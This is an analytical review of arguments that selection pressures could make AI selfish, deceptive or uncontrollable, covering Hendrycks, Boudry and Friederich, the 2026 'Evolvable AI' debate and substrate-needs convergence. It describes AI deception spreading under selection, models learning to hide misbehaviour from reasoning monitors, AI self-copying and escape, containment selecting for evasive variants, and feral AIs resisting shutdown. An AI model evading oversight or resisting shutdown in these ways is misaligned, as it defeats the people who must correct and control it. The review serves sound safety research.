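The most unusual of these institutions is the *AI Leviathan*, a group of AIs with differing goals that could, with human help, stop any one AI from seizing too much power. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate force. Hendrycks takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups escaped the tyranny common among other primates because weaker members banded together against bullies. Hendrycks thinks this may be our best defence against a selfish AI that is already at large, because laws have little effect if nobody can enforce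 them.

Hendrycks acknowledges the dangers of a Leviathan. It works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined. The rest can outmatch an AI that controls 40% of the total power, but not one that controls 55%. Wealth and power tend to concentrate, so one AI could easily become that strong. Human groups also had weapons that let a weak person kill a strong one, and there may be no equivalent against an AI with few vulnerabilities. Worse, AIs that have learned to cooperate against a tyrant could cooperate against humans, which Hendrycks says would be catastrophic.

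To prevent that, he wants the Leviathan to depend on people. Developers might, for instance, design AIs that can't function properly unless humans are doing well. But AIs would be more efficient without this requirement, so selection would favour any that escaped it. Hendrycks admits that the arrangement might only work for a while.

Hendrycks's proposed Leviathan, a group of AIs that would police other AIs, has a serious weakness because it would be subject to the same selection it is supposed to control. Policing takes resources, so a member that left the work to others would gain an advantage over them. Lo and Zhao describe a similar problem among people. Working out which AIs deserve support takes effort, but everybody shares the benefit, so selection can favour people who don't bother. A Leviathan strong enough to overcome these problems would be close to a singleton, so Hendrycks's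 best protection for a multipolar world may work only by making that world less multipolar.

### Boudry and Friederich's reply

In a reply in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) agree that AIs can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they think those conditions are too weak to imply anything about selfishness.

They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces*, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. It places populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Animals that inherit small random variations from their parents are a clear case of natural selection. Empires are a marginal case, since they grow and compete but don't have distinct offspring.

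Unlike in the clear cases of natural selection, engineers make large deliberate changes to AI systems, and companies borrow ideas from their competitors, which mixes the lines of descent. *The Selfish Machine* claims that this weakens natural selection. But that isn't obviously reassuring, because bacteria also pass genes to others that aren't their offspring, which helps antibiotic resistance spread quickly. If a deceptive design sold well, imitation by competitors would spread it faster than inheritance alone.

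Boudry and Friederich's main point concerns the difference between blind and guided selection. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders have killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them. Boudry and Friederich consider an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far. People decided to build and release GPT-5, and GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild.

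Domestication does not guarantee safety. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for lethality while keeping full control of which ones it copied. Domestication also does not remove all of a species' earlier traits. In a popular version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry notes that dogs still occasionally bite and cattle still struggle against slaughter after thousands of years of breeding.

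Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses the minimal definition to show that AIs undergo it, then predicts selfishness, which only blind selection tends to produce. Hendrycks had considered the distinction and rejected it. He thinks people who choose between AIs face so much pressure from rivals that they end up choosing whatever is most competitive, and that one could describe nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection.

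The reply is that competitive pressure can make products safer. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines with bad safety records. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

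Hendrycks also uses aviation, but as an example of good regulation. He reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years, under an agency that must approve every new design. Boudry and Friederich also give regulators part of the credit, so we can't infer from aviation what competition alone would have achieved.

Boudry and Friederich seem to be right that Hendrycks has to show that the people and organisations choosing AIs will in fact favour selfish ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and claims that nothing in the selective pressures on AI would induce a desire for power. That is too confident, because those pressures depend heavily on who is choosing and what they can see.

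### When buyers cannot see the trait that matters

Buyers can easily learn that a plane has crashed or that a dog bites, but it is much harder for them to find out whether an AI behaves honestly when nobody is checking. *The Selfish Machine* grants that modern AI is opaque, but replies that breeders succeeded for centuries without understanding heredity, though they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. However, breeders could judge a dog by its behaviour, while the behaviour that matters in an AI may not appear until after it is sold.

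*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows what can happen to a quality nobody pays for. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of one used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

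One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged agents one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Agents there began by writing about 309 tokens per problem, so a typical agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the end, agents were writing 160 tokens per problem, and their accuracy had fallen to 10%.

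Selection for brevity lowered accuracy, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. In a third set of runs, the researchers replaced agents at random, and accuracy went from 38% to 67%, a change that was not statistically significant, so rewording the prompts can't explain the collapse in accuracy. The agents also can't have been scheming, because they didn't know the payment rule and received no feedback.

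This experiment supports both sides to some extent. The agents gave accurate answers when buyers paid for accuracy, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But when buyers paid for any answer, the agents became nearly useless at the job, even though people had designed every rule of the market. Bad arithmetic is not selfishness in any alarming sense, however, and a real customer would soon notice it.

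Deception is closer to what Hendrycks has in mind. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while humans allocate resources among them. If fooling the human evaluators adds to an AI's success on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a simulation where language-model agents bid against each other for work and then revised their strategies. The agents drifted towards deceiving clients even where honest strategies remained viable. Because they revised their own strategies, this is evidence about competitive pressure more than about selection between lineages.

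Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They object that the AI must already be selfish to want to hide it, which makes the argument circular. They also say that a Darwinian version would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and responding. The first objection fails if deception can arise without a motive, as it did in Avida. The second is stronger, since Ofria eventually caught the problem in Avida.

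Punishing bad behaviour more severely may not help. In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties produce genuine compliance only if they are strong enough to deter self-directed behaviour but not so strong that evading them becomes the better strategy. They cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

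### When the buyer is an army or another AI

Consumers may prefer safe products, but armies buy AI too. In the popular version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry argues that even a hostile state would not want machines that ignored its orders or turned on their makers. This is true, but armies might still accept a risk of disloyalty in exchange for speed or power.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, military leaders believe that handing control of their weapons to AI carries a 10% chance of losing control of the AI, but that they will certainly lose the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. Suppose they consider losing control of the AI five times as bad as losing the war. Handing over the weapons is then, in expectation, half as bad as losing the war, so they do it. The rest of the world might judge the risk very differently, since it would share the consequences of an AI out of control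 but care much less who won. Even a perfectly loyal AI could kill a great many people on the other side.

The domestication argument also weakens when AIs choose other AIs. Suppose a company lets an AI purchasing agent choose which models to use, and developers build whatever such agents buy. Human preferences then affect selection only through the agent's instructions. If those instructions mention cost and speed, the market will resemble the one in which Pilgrim and colleagues charged only for tokens.

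Boudry and Friederich answer that AIs in charge of their own evolution would plan it intelligently, so selection would still not be blind. But guided selection made dogs friendly to humans because humans guided it. An AI might breed its successors with great foresight for purposes unrelated to us. Boudry and Friederich partly recognise this, saying that the absence of blind selection does not rule out other catastrophes. They also set aside *instrumental convergence*, the argument that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Boudry considers that argument weaker than the evolutionary one, and says in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that it rests on contested assumptions. If it is sound, though, even a carefully bred AI might seek power.

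### What both sides accept

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs which reproduced without human supervision and competed for computing time or money would be a grave danger. They call such AIs "feral", after domesticated animals that escape and breed on their own. Feral AIs might come to resist being switched off or reprogrammed, because those that did not resist would leave fewer copies. *The Selfish Machine* illustrates the danger with Robotic Park, a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army seals millions of robots inside a walled jungle. The robots fight for control of the factory that builds them, the winners reproduce, and each generation is deadlier than the last.

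Writing their paper changed Boudry's and Friederich's minds a little. Boudry now takes evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich worries less about evolution producing selfish AIs but still fears other disasters. Boudry sees no sign that we are heading for feral AI any time soon. Hendrycks thinks competition will push us towards it, because companies that leave more decisions to their AIs will beat companies that don't.

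The remaining disagreement is partly about how much human involvement counts as control. A manager who must approve each model that an AI recommends formally controls which models are reproduced, but if she never refuses, the AI is making that choice in practice.

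## The 2026 dispute over AI that evolves without human control

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people may soon lose the control over AI reproduction that Boudry and Friederich found reassuring. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April, and by July it had led to an argument with Boudry in the same journal. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels is an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry is an evolutionary biologist. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith wrote the 1995 book that introduced the idea of major evolutionary transitions.

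### Major transitions and evolvable AI

A major transition changes either what evolves or how it stores and passes on information. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. In some, things that used to reproduce separately became parts of a larger thing that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, microbes merged into the complex cells from which animals and plants descend, and single cells formed bodies. The change from RNA to DNA instead made genetic information more stable.

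Müller and colleagues think AI could bring about another major transition, in which it replaces or at least dominates humans. They point out that AI systems are becoming more complex, and that teams of agents blur what counts as a single AI. Brooks replies that ordinary evolution also produces such trends on a smaller scale, so they aren't yet evidence of a major transition. Even if Brooks is right, AI could still be dangerous, just as an invasive species can do great damage without any transition.

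They use *evolvable AI* to mean AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. The part that evolves can therefore be much smaller than a whole model, such as a prompt or an adapter (a small file of adjustments that changes how a large model behaves). Copying large models with variation takes a lot of resources, but copying prompts and adapters this way takes few, so the size of the models may not hold evolution back much.

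### Why it need not be clever

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that AI could be dangerous well below human-level intelligence. It gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates the mammals it infects. Müller and colleagues suggest that the more important milestone may be when AI becomes complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity.

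They also argue that AI and people depend on some of the same resources, so an AI that replicates efficiently will sooner or later take something we need to survive. But that could take a very long time. An escaped program that used 1% of the world's computing power would be a nuisance, and the computers' owners would limit its growth by trying to take that power back.

Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do, because it can pass on what it has learned and redesign itself without waiting for lucky mutations. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model this advantage. In each generation of their model, individuals choose between two actions, of which only one succeeds. If the first succeeds with probability $p$, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction $p$ of its members choose it. (A lineage that puts everyone on one action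 dies out the first time that action fails.) When a fraction $f$ choose it instead, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth falls in each generation by

$$\mathcal{R}_p(f)=p\log\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Suppose conditions change so that the first action succeeds 80% of the time, but the members of almost every lineage still split evenly between the two actions. The formula gives a loss of 0.19, so these lineages grow about 18% less per generation than a well-adapted one. If the well-adapted lineage starts out a million times smaller than the rest, selection alone takes about 72 generations on average to make it as large as they are. Now suppose the other lineages can learn, and each generation passes on a correction that halves its error. After three generations, 76% of their members choose the first action, and they grow only 0.4% less per generation than the well-adapted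 lineage.

Lo and Zhao find that agents that learn well enough adapt even faster if they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. But if the agents judge "best" by the wrong standard, generating more variants only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Boudry has argued that a desire for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve, unless someone programmed it in. That is less reassuring for AI than for animals, because animals cannot pass on most of what they learn.

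### From breeder to ecosystem

Müller and colleagues describe two ways in which AI could evolve. In a *breeder scenario*, humans decide what counts as success and control which variants reproduce. Programmers have done this with genetic algorithms since the 1960s, and developers now evolve prompts and whole models the same way. In an *ecosystem scenario*, variants compete and spread in an open environment, and nobody controls which ones reproduce. Tierra worked like this, though inside a sealed simulation.

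They think some current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. The agents can become better at programming, which makes them better at producing successors. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that success still depends mainly on two coding tests that humans chose. He seems right that this is breeding, since the researchers can change the tests or stop the process. But their control depends on the quality of the tests, and Avida's organisms evolved to pass one that was meant to stop them.

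A system could also move towards the ecosystem scenario after its developer publishes its weights, because anyone can then copy and modify it. The developer may have selected for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal may select for the ability to get past filters. Müller and colleagues say this resembles ecology more than the breeding of domestic animals.

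Boudry replies that having many breeders is different from having none. Thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a central plan, and their different tastes pulled the breeds in different directions. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that AIs will all become selfish. A criminal who breeds a harmful AI is still choosing its traits, so Boudry blames the criminal rather than blind evolution. That distinction is fair, but it does little to help the victims. Also, whatever else users want, every variant has to get copied and stay in use, so traits that help with this have an advantage everywhere.

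The clearest route to the ecosystem scenario is for AI to escape human control. Boudry himself thinks self-replicating AI will plausibly escape at some point, by accident or because someone releases it. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to contain it would then select for the systems that evade them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

This could happen quickly. Suppose each sweep by defenders deletes 99% of the ordinary copies of an escaped agent but only 50% of a variant that hides better. The variant starts as one copy in 10,000, and both kinds multiply equally fast between sweeps. It will make up 0.5% of the population after the first sweep, 20% after the second and 93% after the third. Acting early therefore matters more than sweeping repeatedly, since a single sweep when there were only 20 copies, all of the ordinary kind, would have had an 82% chance of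 deleting every one.

### The proposed controls

Müller and colleagues propose three kinds of control:

- **Gating replication.** AI systems should not be able to reproduce without human permission. The authors want this control to be centralised and complete.
- **Treating model variants as genetic material.** Adapters, fine-tuned versions and merged models carry traits from one system to another, so regulators should control them as a form of heredity.
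- **Reshaping selection pressures.** People should change what makes a variant successful, so that controllable systems do better than uncontrollable ones.

They also recommend running evolving systems only in isolation until people have tested and understood the results. In The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), the neurologist Steven Novella wonders whether that would be enough, since a deceptive system might appear safe until somebody released it.

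Gating would be the most effective control if it worked, but it is the hardest to achieve in a multipolar world. A company or state that ignored the rule could gain an advantage, and the paper's argument about containment implies that partial control may breed evasion. Complete control would require something very close to Bostrom's singleton, at least in this one area.

### The July exchange

Boudry's letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, condenses the argument of his longer essay. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. His complaint is that Müller and colleagues overstate how close AI is to evolving in that way. They defended their warning in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and he answered them in turn in *What Does AI Want?*

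The paper says that even breeding can go wrong, because people will be able to judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. A model that fails catastrophically once in every 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of getting through a 10,000-task test without such a failure. If customers then give it a billion tasks, it will fail catastrophically about 10,000 times. Boudry repeats his earlier point that breeders managed without understanding heredity, but breeders did not sell a million identical copies of one animal, as a developer can with a model.

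The authors add that AI becomes harder to control as it becomes more useful. Breeding cows for milk and wheat for grain didn't make either harder to control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people or escape. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability need not bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, so its skill wouldn't help it escape. An agent that writes code and operates computers has skills that could help it escape, and it could spread without wanting to.

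They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues fear that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire new abilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. In his view, a model put in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write. Deception in animals evolved because it helped the deceivers reproduce, but he says it doesn't help a deployed model do so. He also points out that developers retrain models when they notice deception.

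However, retraining works only against deception that developers notice. Boudry also goes too far in saying that a model's future never depends on whether it deceives anyone. Companies keep and build on the models that do well with customers and evaluators, and in Harris's theory of self-designing AIs, deception can spread through this kind of selection.

To indicate how soon the danger might arrive, Müller and colleagues cite reports that current AI systems have already copied themselves, in some cases without explicit prompting or authorisation. They concede that this is not yet a consequence of evolution. A million identical copies of an agent could do a lot of damage without evolving, but natural selection requires more than copying. The reports do not show that copies inherit differences that affect how well they spread, or that some variants have outcompeted others in the open.

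Because nobody knows how close the danger is, the paper appeals to the precautionary principle. It quotes the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The paper concludes that when experts consider the collapse of society possible, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst. This goes further than the declaration, which asks only for cost-effective measures.

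Boudry objects that caution can also kill people. He blames it for deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power, and for the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, even though COVID itself caused far more clots. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and it would have few downsides. The case for precaution is therefore much stronger for this ban than for restricting AI development in general.

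The original paper also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry thought this compared AI to the evolution of the coronavirus, and objected that the virus's ancestors had gone through an immensely long period of selection in the wild, while AI had gone through none. The authors say he misunderstood them, and that they meant people already knew before the pandemic how animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AIs will cause trouble.

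Boudry doesn't think an escape would end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a catastrophe, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and obedient AIs could help hunt down feral ones. But parasites need living hosts, which is why the number of parasites in Tierra crashed when hosts became scarce. An AI that competed with us for electricity would need us only while it relied on people to run the power stations. Boudry himself mentions as an exception that our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction. He replies that those animals were not clever, while feral AIs would face domesticated AIs as opponents. His argument therefore depends on AI defenders that stay loyal and keep up with the feral AIs.

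### Thresholds and signs of an ecosystem

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They want regulators to ask whether an AI system could become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. They suggest assessing five properties:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances of itself;
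- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging;
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, profits or attempts to shut them down;
- whether it has access to the outside world, for instance through web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memory and adapters. They would ban from the market any system that could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. These rules are clearer than anything in the original proposal, but most are prohibitions. Rana and Singh don't say how much inherited variation is too much, or how a regulator should combine the five properties into one judgement.

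A system could have all five properties without evolving in the wild. The ecosystem scenario would have begun if AI agents were reproducing on computers that nobody had assigned to them, and some variants were becoming more common because of inherited traits. Suppose cloud providers delete runaway agents that they recognise by a pattern of activity. A few agents lack the pattern and survive, their copies lack it too, and after several rounds of deletion the pattern disappears from the population. If the same thing happened in separate networks, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

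It wouldn't matter whether the trait began as a copying error or an agent wrote it deliberately, as long as no person was choosing which variants survived. A single escaped agent would not be enough to show evolution without human control, and neither would thousands of modified models that people had chosen to download. Official ancestry records would be of little use because escaped agents would not keep them, so investigators would have to collect copies and reconstruct their family tree, as virologists do with samples from patients.

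### Humans and AI as one individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think evolution could also make AI and humans more cooperative. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they argue that the two might come to depend on each other so heavily that selection acts on them as a unit. The precedent is the merger of microbes that produced complex cells. One of those microbes became the mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy but can no longer live on their own.

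Humans and AI could become a new kind of organism only if they reproduced together and their offspring inherited the combination. Dependence alone is not enough, since people also depend on language and have not formed a new kind of organism with it. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that one way to make the combination heritable is for parents' AI devices to pass their contents on to their children's devices. Families whose combination of people and AI worked well might then have more descendants.

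Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes. In the first, AI systems that never reproduce become permanent infrastructure and affect which humans thrive, but this does not create a new individual. In the second, AI lineages that already reproduce form partnerships with humans. In the third, children inherit AI as part of their development. He also discusses contagious cancers, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, which began as an animal's own cells and became independent lineages that harm their hosts. AI, which began as something humans made, could also become an independent lineage that harms us.

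The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) quotes Hochberg as saying that a merger of humans and AI would not necessarily be threatening, since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more stable forms of organisation. This may be true of human survival, because an AI that could reproduce only through human families would benefit from keeping them alive. It is much less reassuring about human influence, since mitochondria have survived for over a billion years with little control over what animals do.

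The arrangement would also be fragile. If an AI could spread by download as well as by inheritance, it could leave more copies by neglecting its human family and appealing to strangers. In the institute's account of a possible merger, humans supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information. Once machines could build and power their own hardware, AI would no longer need humans for either.

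## The argument that machines and living things need incompatible conditions

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that machines able to build and power their own hardware would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for everything else. They call this *substrate needs convergence*, where "substrate" means the physical material a system is made of. Making and running hardware requires particular conditions. Landry and Ellen think that parts of an AI that happen to create those conditions will outlast and outnumber parts that don't, and that the conditions are deadly to living things. The introduction to a series of posts on the theory, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it.

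If this argument is right, neither a singleton nor a multipolar world would be safe, and the choice between them would affect only how long humans survived.

The argument covers only AI that could run its own mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations. Ellen (2025), in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, calls this "fully autonomous AI" and doesn't expect it in the next few years. He mentions an argument by Igor Krawczuk that companies may never build it, because human workers heal, adapt and feed themselves, and companies can lay them off when business is bad.

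### The nine steps

Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) divides the argument into nine steps. Petillo takes no position on whether the argument is true and tries only to show that it is plausible.

1. No system can perfectly sense, model or act on its surroundings.
2. A machine that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that it did not foresee.
3. Some of its new parts will turn out to favour growth more than the AI intended.
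4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Holding them back for good would take more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs gradually replace the rest.
7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore keeps expanding and eventually destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

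Petillo explains the limits on prediction with a comparison between a gas and three bodies orbiting each other. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. With three orbiting bodies, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every year, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten years. How well an AI could control its own effects depends on whether the world behaves more like the gas or the three bodies, and it surely behaves like each in different places.

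The parts that grow could come from code the AI has learned, changes in how it assembles hardware, or old parts connected in new ways, as well as from copying mistakes. Suppose one factory's maintenance program orders spare parts slightly too early. The factory has fewer stoppages as a result, so the AI copies that factory's settings to other factories. They all begin to use more metal and electricity than anyone planned, even though no part of the system had the goal of expanding.

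Petillo compares such parts to cancer, which the immune system usually suppresses but sometimes doesn't. Ellen thinks an AI's defences would do worse than ours, because cancer harms the body, whereas parts that favour growth would help the AI as a whole to persist. He compares humans who restrain the AI for their own benefit to parasites, and a safety mechanism that removed growing parts to a faulty immune system that kills useful gut bacteria. In his view, selection would eliminate such a mechanism. This is a good reason not to expect natural selection to protect us. But people keep up many practices that selection disfavours, such as contraception, and an AI might likewise choose to maintain a disadvantageous safety mechanism.

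*The convergent dynamic we missed*, an earlier post by Ellen, points out that making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, while computers run most efficiently when they are very cold. Human bodies would burn at the first temperature and freeze at the second. Machines would also do better with less oxygen and water, since both help metal rust.

However, chip factories already produce these temperatures inside furnaces while people work safely in the same building. Incompatible needs become deadly only if the machines grow enough to spread their preferred conditions over most of the planet, or to leave too little land and energy for humans.

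### How it differs from instrumental convergence

Boudry and Friederich set aside *instrumental convergence*, a better-known argument that AIs will seek resources and avoid being switched off because both help with almost any goal. An AI that wanted only to cure a disease might therefore buy up computing power and resist shutdown.

In that case the AI plans to acquire resources because they serve its goal. Substrate needs convergence requires no such plan. The factories in the example above used more metal because the settings that used more metal spread. *The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts optimisation inside the system, for explicit goals, with selection from outside it, for needs that the system may not represent.

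Good enough alignment would solve the problem of instrumental convergence, because an AI that cared enough about people might decide that more computers weren't worth the harm. Landry and Ellen think it would not solve the problem they describe, because selection also acts on effects that the AI hasn't noticed. Inspecting an AI's plans might not reveal the problem either. Someone would have to notice which parts were becoming more common, and why.

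Landry and Ellen also apply the argument to a single AI. Natural selection requires a population, and *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* treats any large AI as a population of hardware parts that store different code, wear out and need replacing. Some of that code will be better than the rest at getting its hardware maintained and copied. Ellen considers Hendrycks's argument about selfish AIs roughly right but incomplete, because selection would act on the hardware and code whether they belonged to competing companies or to a single AI.

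This seems correct, but selection within a singleton would probably be much weaker. A central AI could decide which parts its factories built, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. It could also inspect every part. In a multipolar world nobody could inspect every part, because rival owners would not give each other access.

### Landry's "No People as Pets"

Landry makes another argument for the same conclusion in the dialogue *No People as Pets*. As *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises it, humans and self-sufficient machines could both survive only if a barrier separated their environments. Only the machines would be strong enough to maintain the barrier, and they would have to maintain it perfectly forever. A single pinhole could let through a machine that replicated until it had consumed everything alive.

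The machines would therefore need a reason to go on protecting us. Landry looks for one in trade, and claims that everything people exchange derives from physical labour, intelligence or reproduction. Machines would be better than us at the first two and have no use for the third, so we would have nothing to offer and they would have no reason to keep up the barrier. (An economist would object that someone who is worse at everything can still have something worth trading, though perhaps not at a price they could live on.)

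Linsefors objected that this only restates the usual alignment problem, since everyone already agrees that an AI not designed to care about us probably won't. Landry replied that alignment depends on metabolism, so that agents that need the same things from their environment will come to share aims, and agents with different needs will develop different ones. But chimpanzees have almost the same metabolism as we do, and we have taken most of their habitat. The summary itself uses chimpanzees to show that even a carbon-based AI would compete with us for resources. Shared needs are therefore not enough for alignment, and Landry would need a further argument to show that they are necessary.

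The demand for a perfect barrier is also too strict. Suppose the barrier has a 1% chance of failing in its first century, and the machines improve it so that the chance halves in each century after that. The chance that it ever fails is then less than 2%, because the sum of 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on never exceeds 2%. If the chance stayed at 1% per century, the barrier would almost certainly fail eventually. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* sets a more reasonable standard, an acceptably low and soundly guaranteed limit on the risk of extinction over about 500 years.

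### Step five and the missing proof

The argument depends on step five, the claim that the control needed exceeds the control possible. Petillo doesn't prove this claim in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* and says a proof is beyond the post's scope. Ellen agreed in the comments that this step was the main crux, and Petillo accepted that the conclusion doesn't follow if the claim is false.

When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen did not give one. He said the reasoning used an unfamiliar analytical language and people tended to dismiss it after some light reading. He wanted readers to understand the overall shape of the argument before he explained how Landry had formalised it. That may be a sensible way to teach a difficult idea, but it leaves readers without a proof to check.

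His case in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* is the fullest so far. To control its effects, an AI has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with its goal, and correct the difference. It will miss something at each stage, and the losses multiply. If each of the five stages caught 90% of what mattered, the whole process would catch only 59%. Selection, by contrast, acts on every physical effect that helps a part to persist, including effects that nobody has measured. Ellen concludes that the AI will be unable to correct some effects that are lethal to humans, and that these will accumulate.

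To keep us alive, an AI would only have to control the effects that could kill us, even though selection acts on more effects than it could ever track. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without tracking a single molecule of air. Some deadly effects, such as a fall in oxygen or a rise in temperature, are easy to measure even if nobody knows the cause. Ellen would have to show that others remain both undetected and uncorrectable until it is too late.

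*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* considers the suggestion that an AI could protect humans by keeping a limited number of measurements, such as temperature, within a safe range. Its main answer is that humans would have nothing to offer the AI in exchange. That is a reason an AI might not want to protect us, but step five is about whether it could.

The same summary also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in computer science. The theorem implies that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way, such as safely. But it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, or from running only programs with such a proof. The reply is that we could not restrict an AI that rewrites itself to such programs, which may be true but does not follow from Rice's theorem.

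Step five is a conjecture, because nobody appears to have published a proof since then that outsiders could check. *The Control Problem*, which Ellen posted in 2023, states flatly that no method exists to contain the effects of self-sufficient learning machinery. Yet in July 2025, the page describing *Limits to Control*, the research field that grew up around such claims, still listed impossibility theorems as something the field aimed to discover and verify. Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg planned to work through some of Landry's reasoning at a workshop that year, but Ellen reports other discussions distracted them.

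### Error correction and engineering

Software can copy itself almost perfectly, and selection requires variation. A program can detect damage to a file by computing a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the file. With a 256-bit checksum, a random error has about a 1 in $10^{77}$ chance of going unnoticed. One commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that an AI could run many copies of itself, which would constantly check each other's software and switch off any copy that had changed.

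Ellen accepts that this works for single bits. He replies that an AI that keeps learning has to change its own code, and a checksum can show that the code has changed but not whether the change is dangerous. Hardware also varies, since no two chips come out of a factory exactly alike. He says that anyone who denies that selection would occur has to assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever had the slightest advantage.

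That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks there would be no selection at all, but selection can occur without changing much. A variant with a tiny advantage may disappear by chance, or the AI may replace the part carrying it before it spreads. A commenter on *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* suggested a design in which the AI's core intelligence and goals never change, while it controls simpler machines that can adapt. Ellen thinks the core would still have to learn in order to control a changing world, but learning new facts need not mean acquiring new goals. This design is probably the most promising way around the argument, if anyone can build it.

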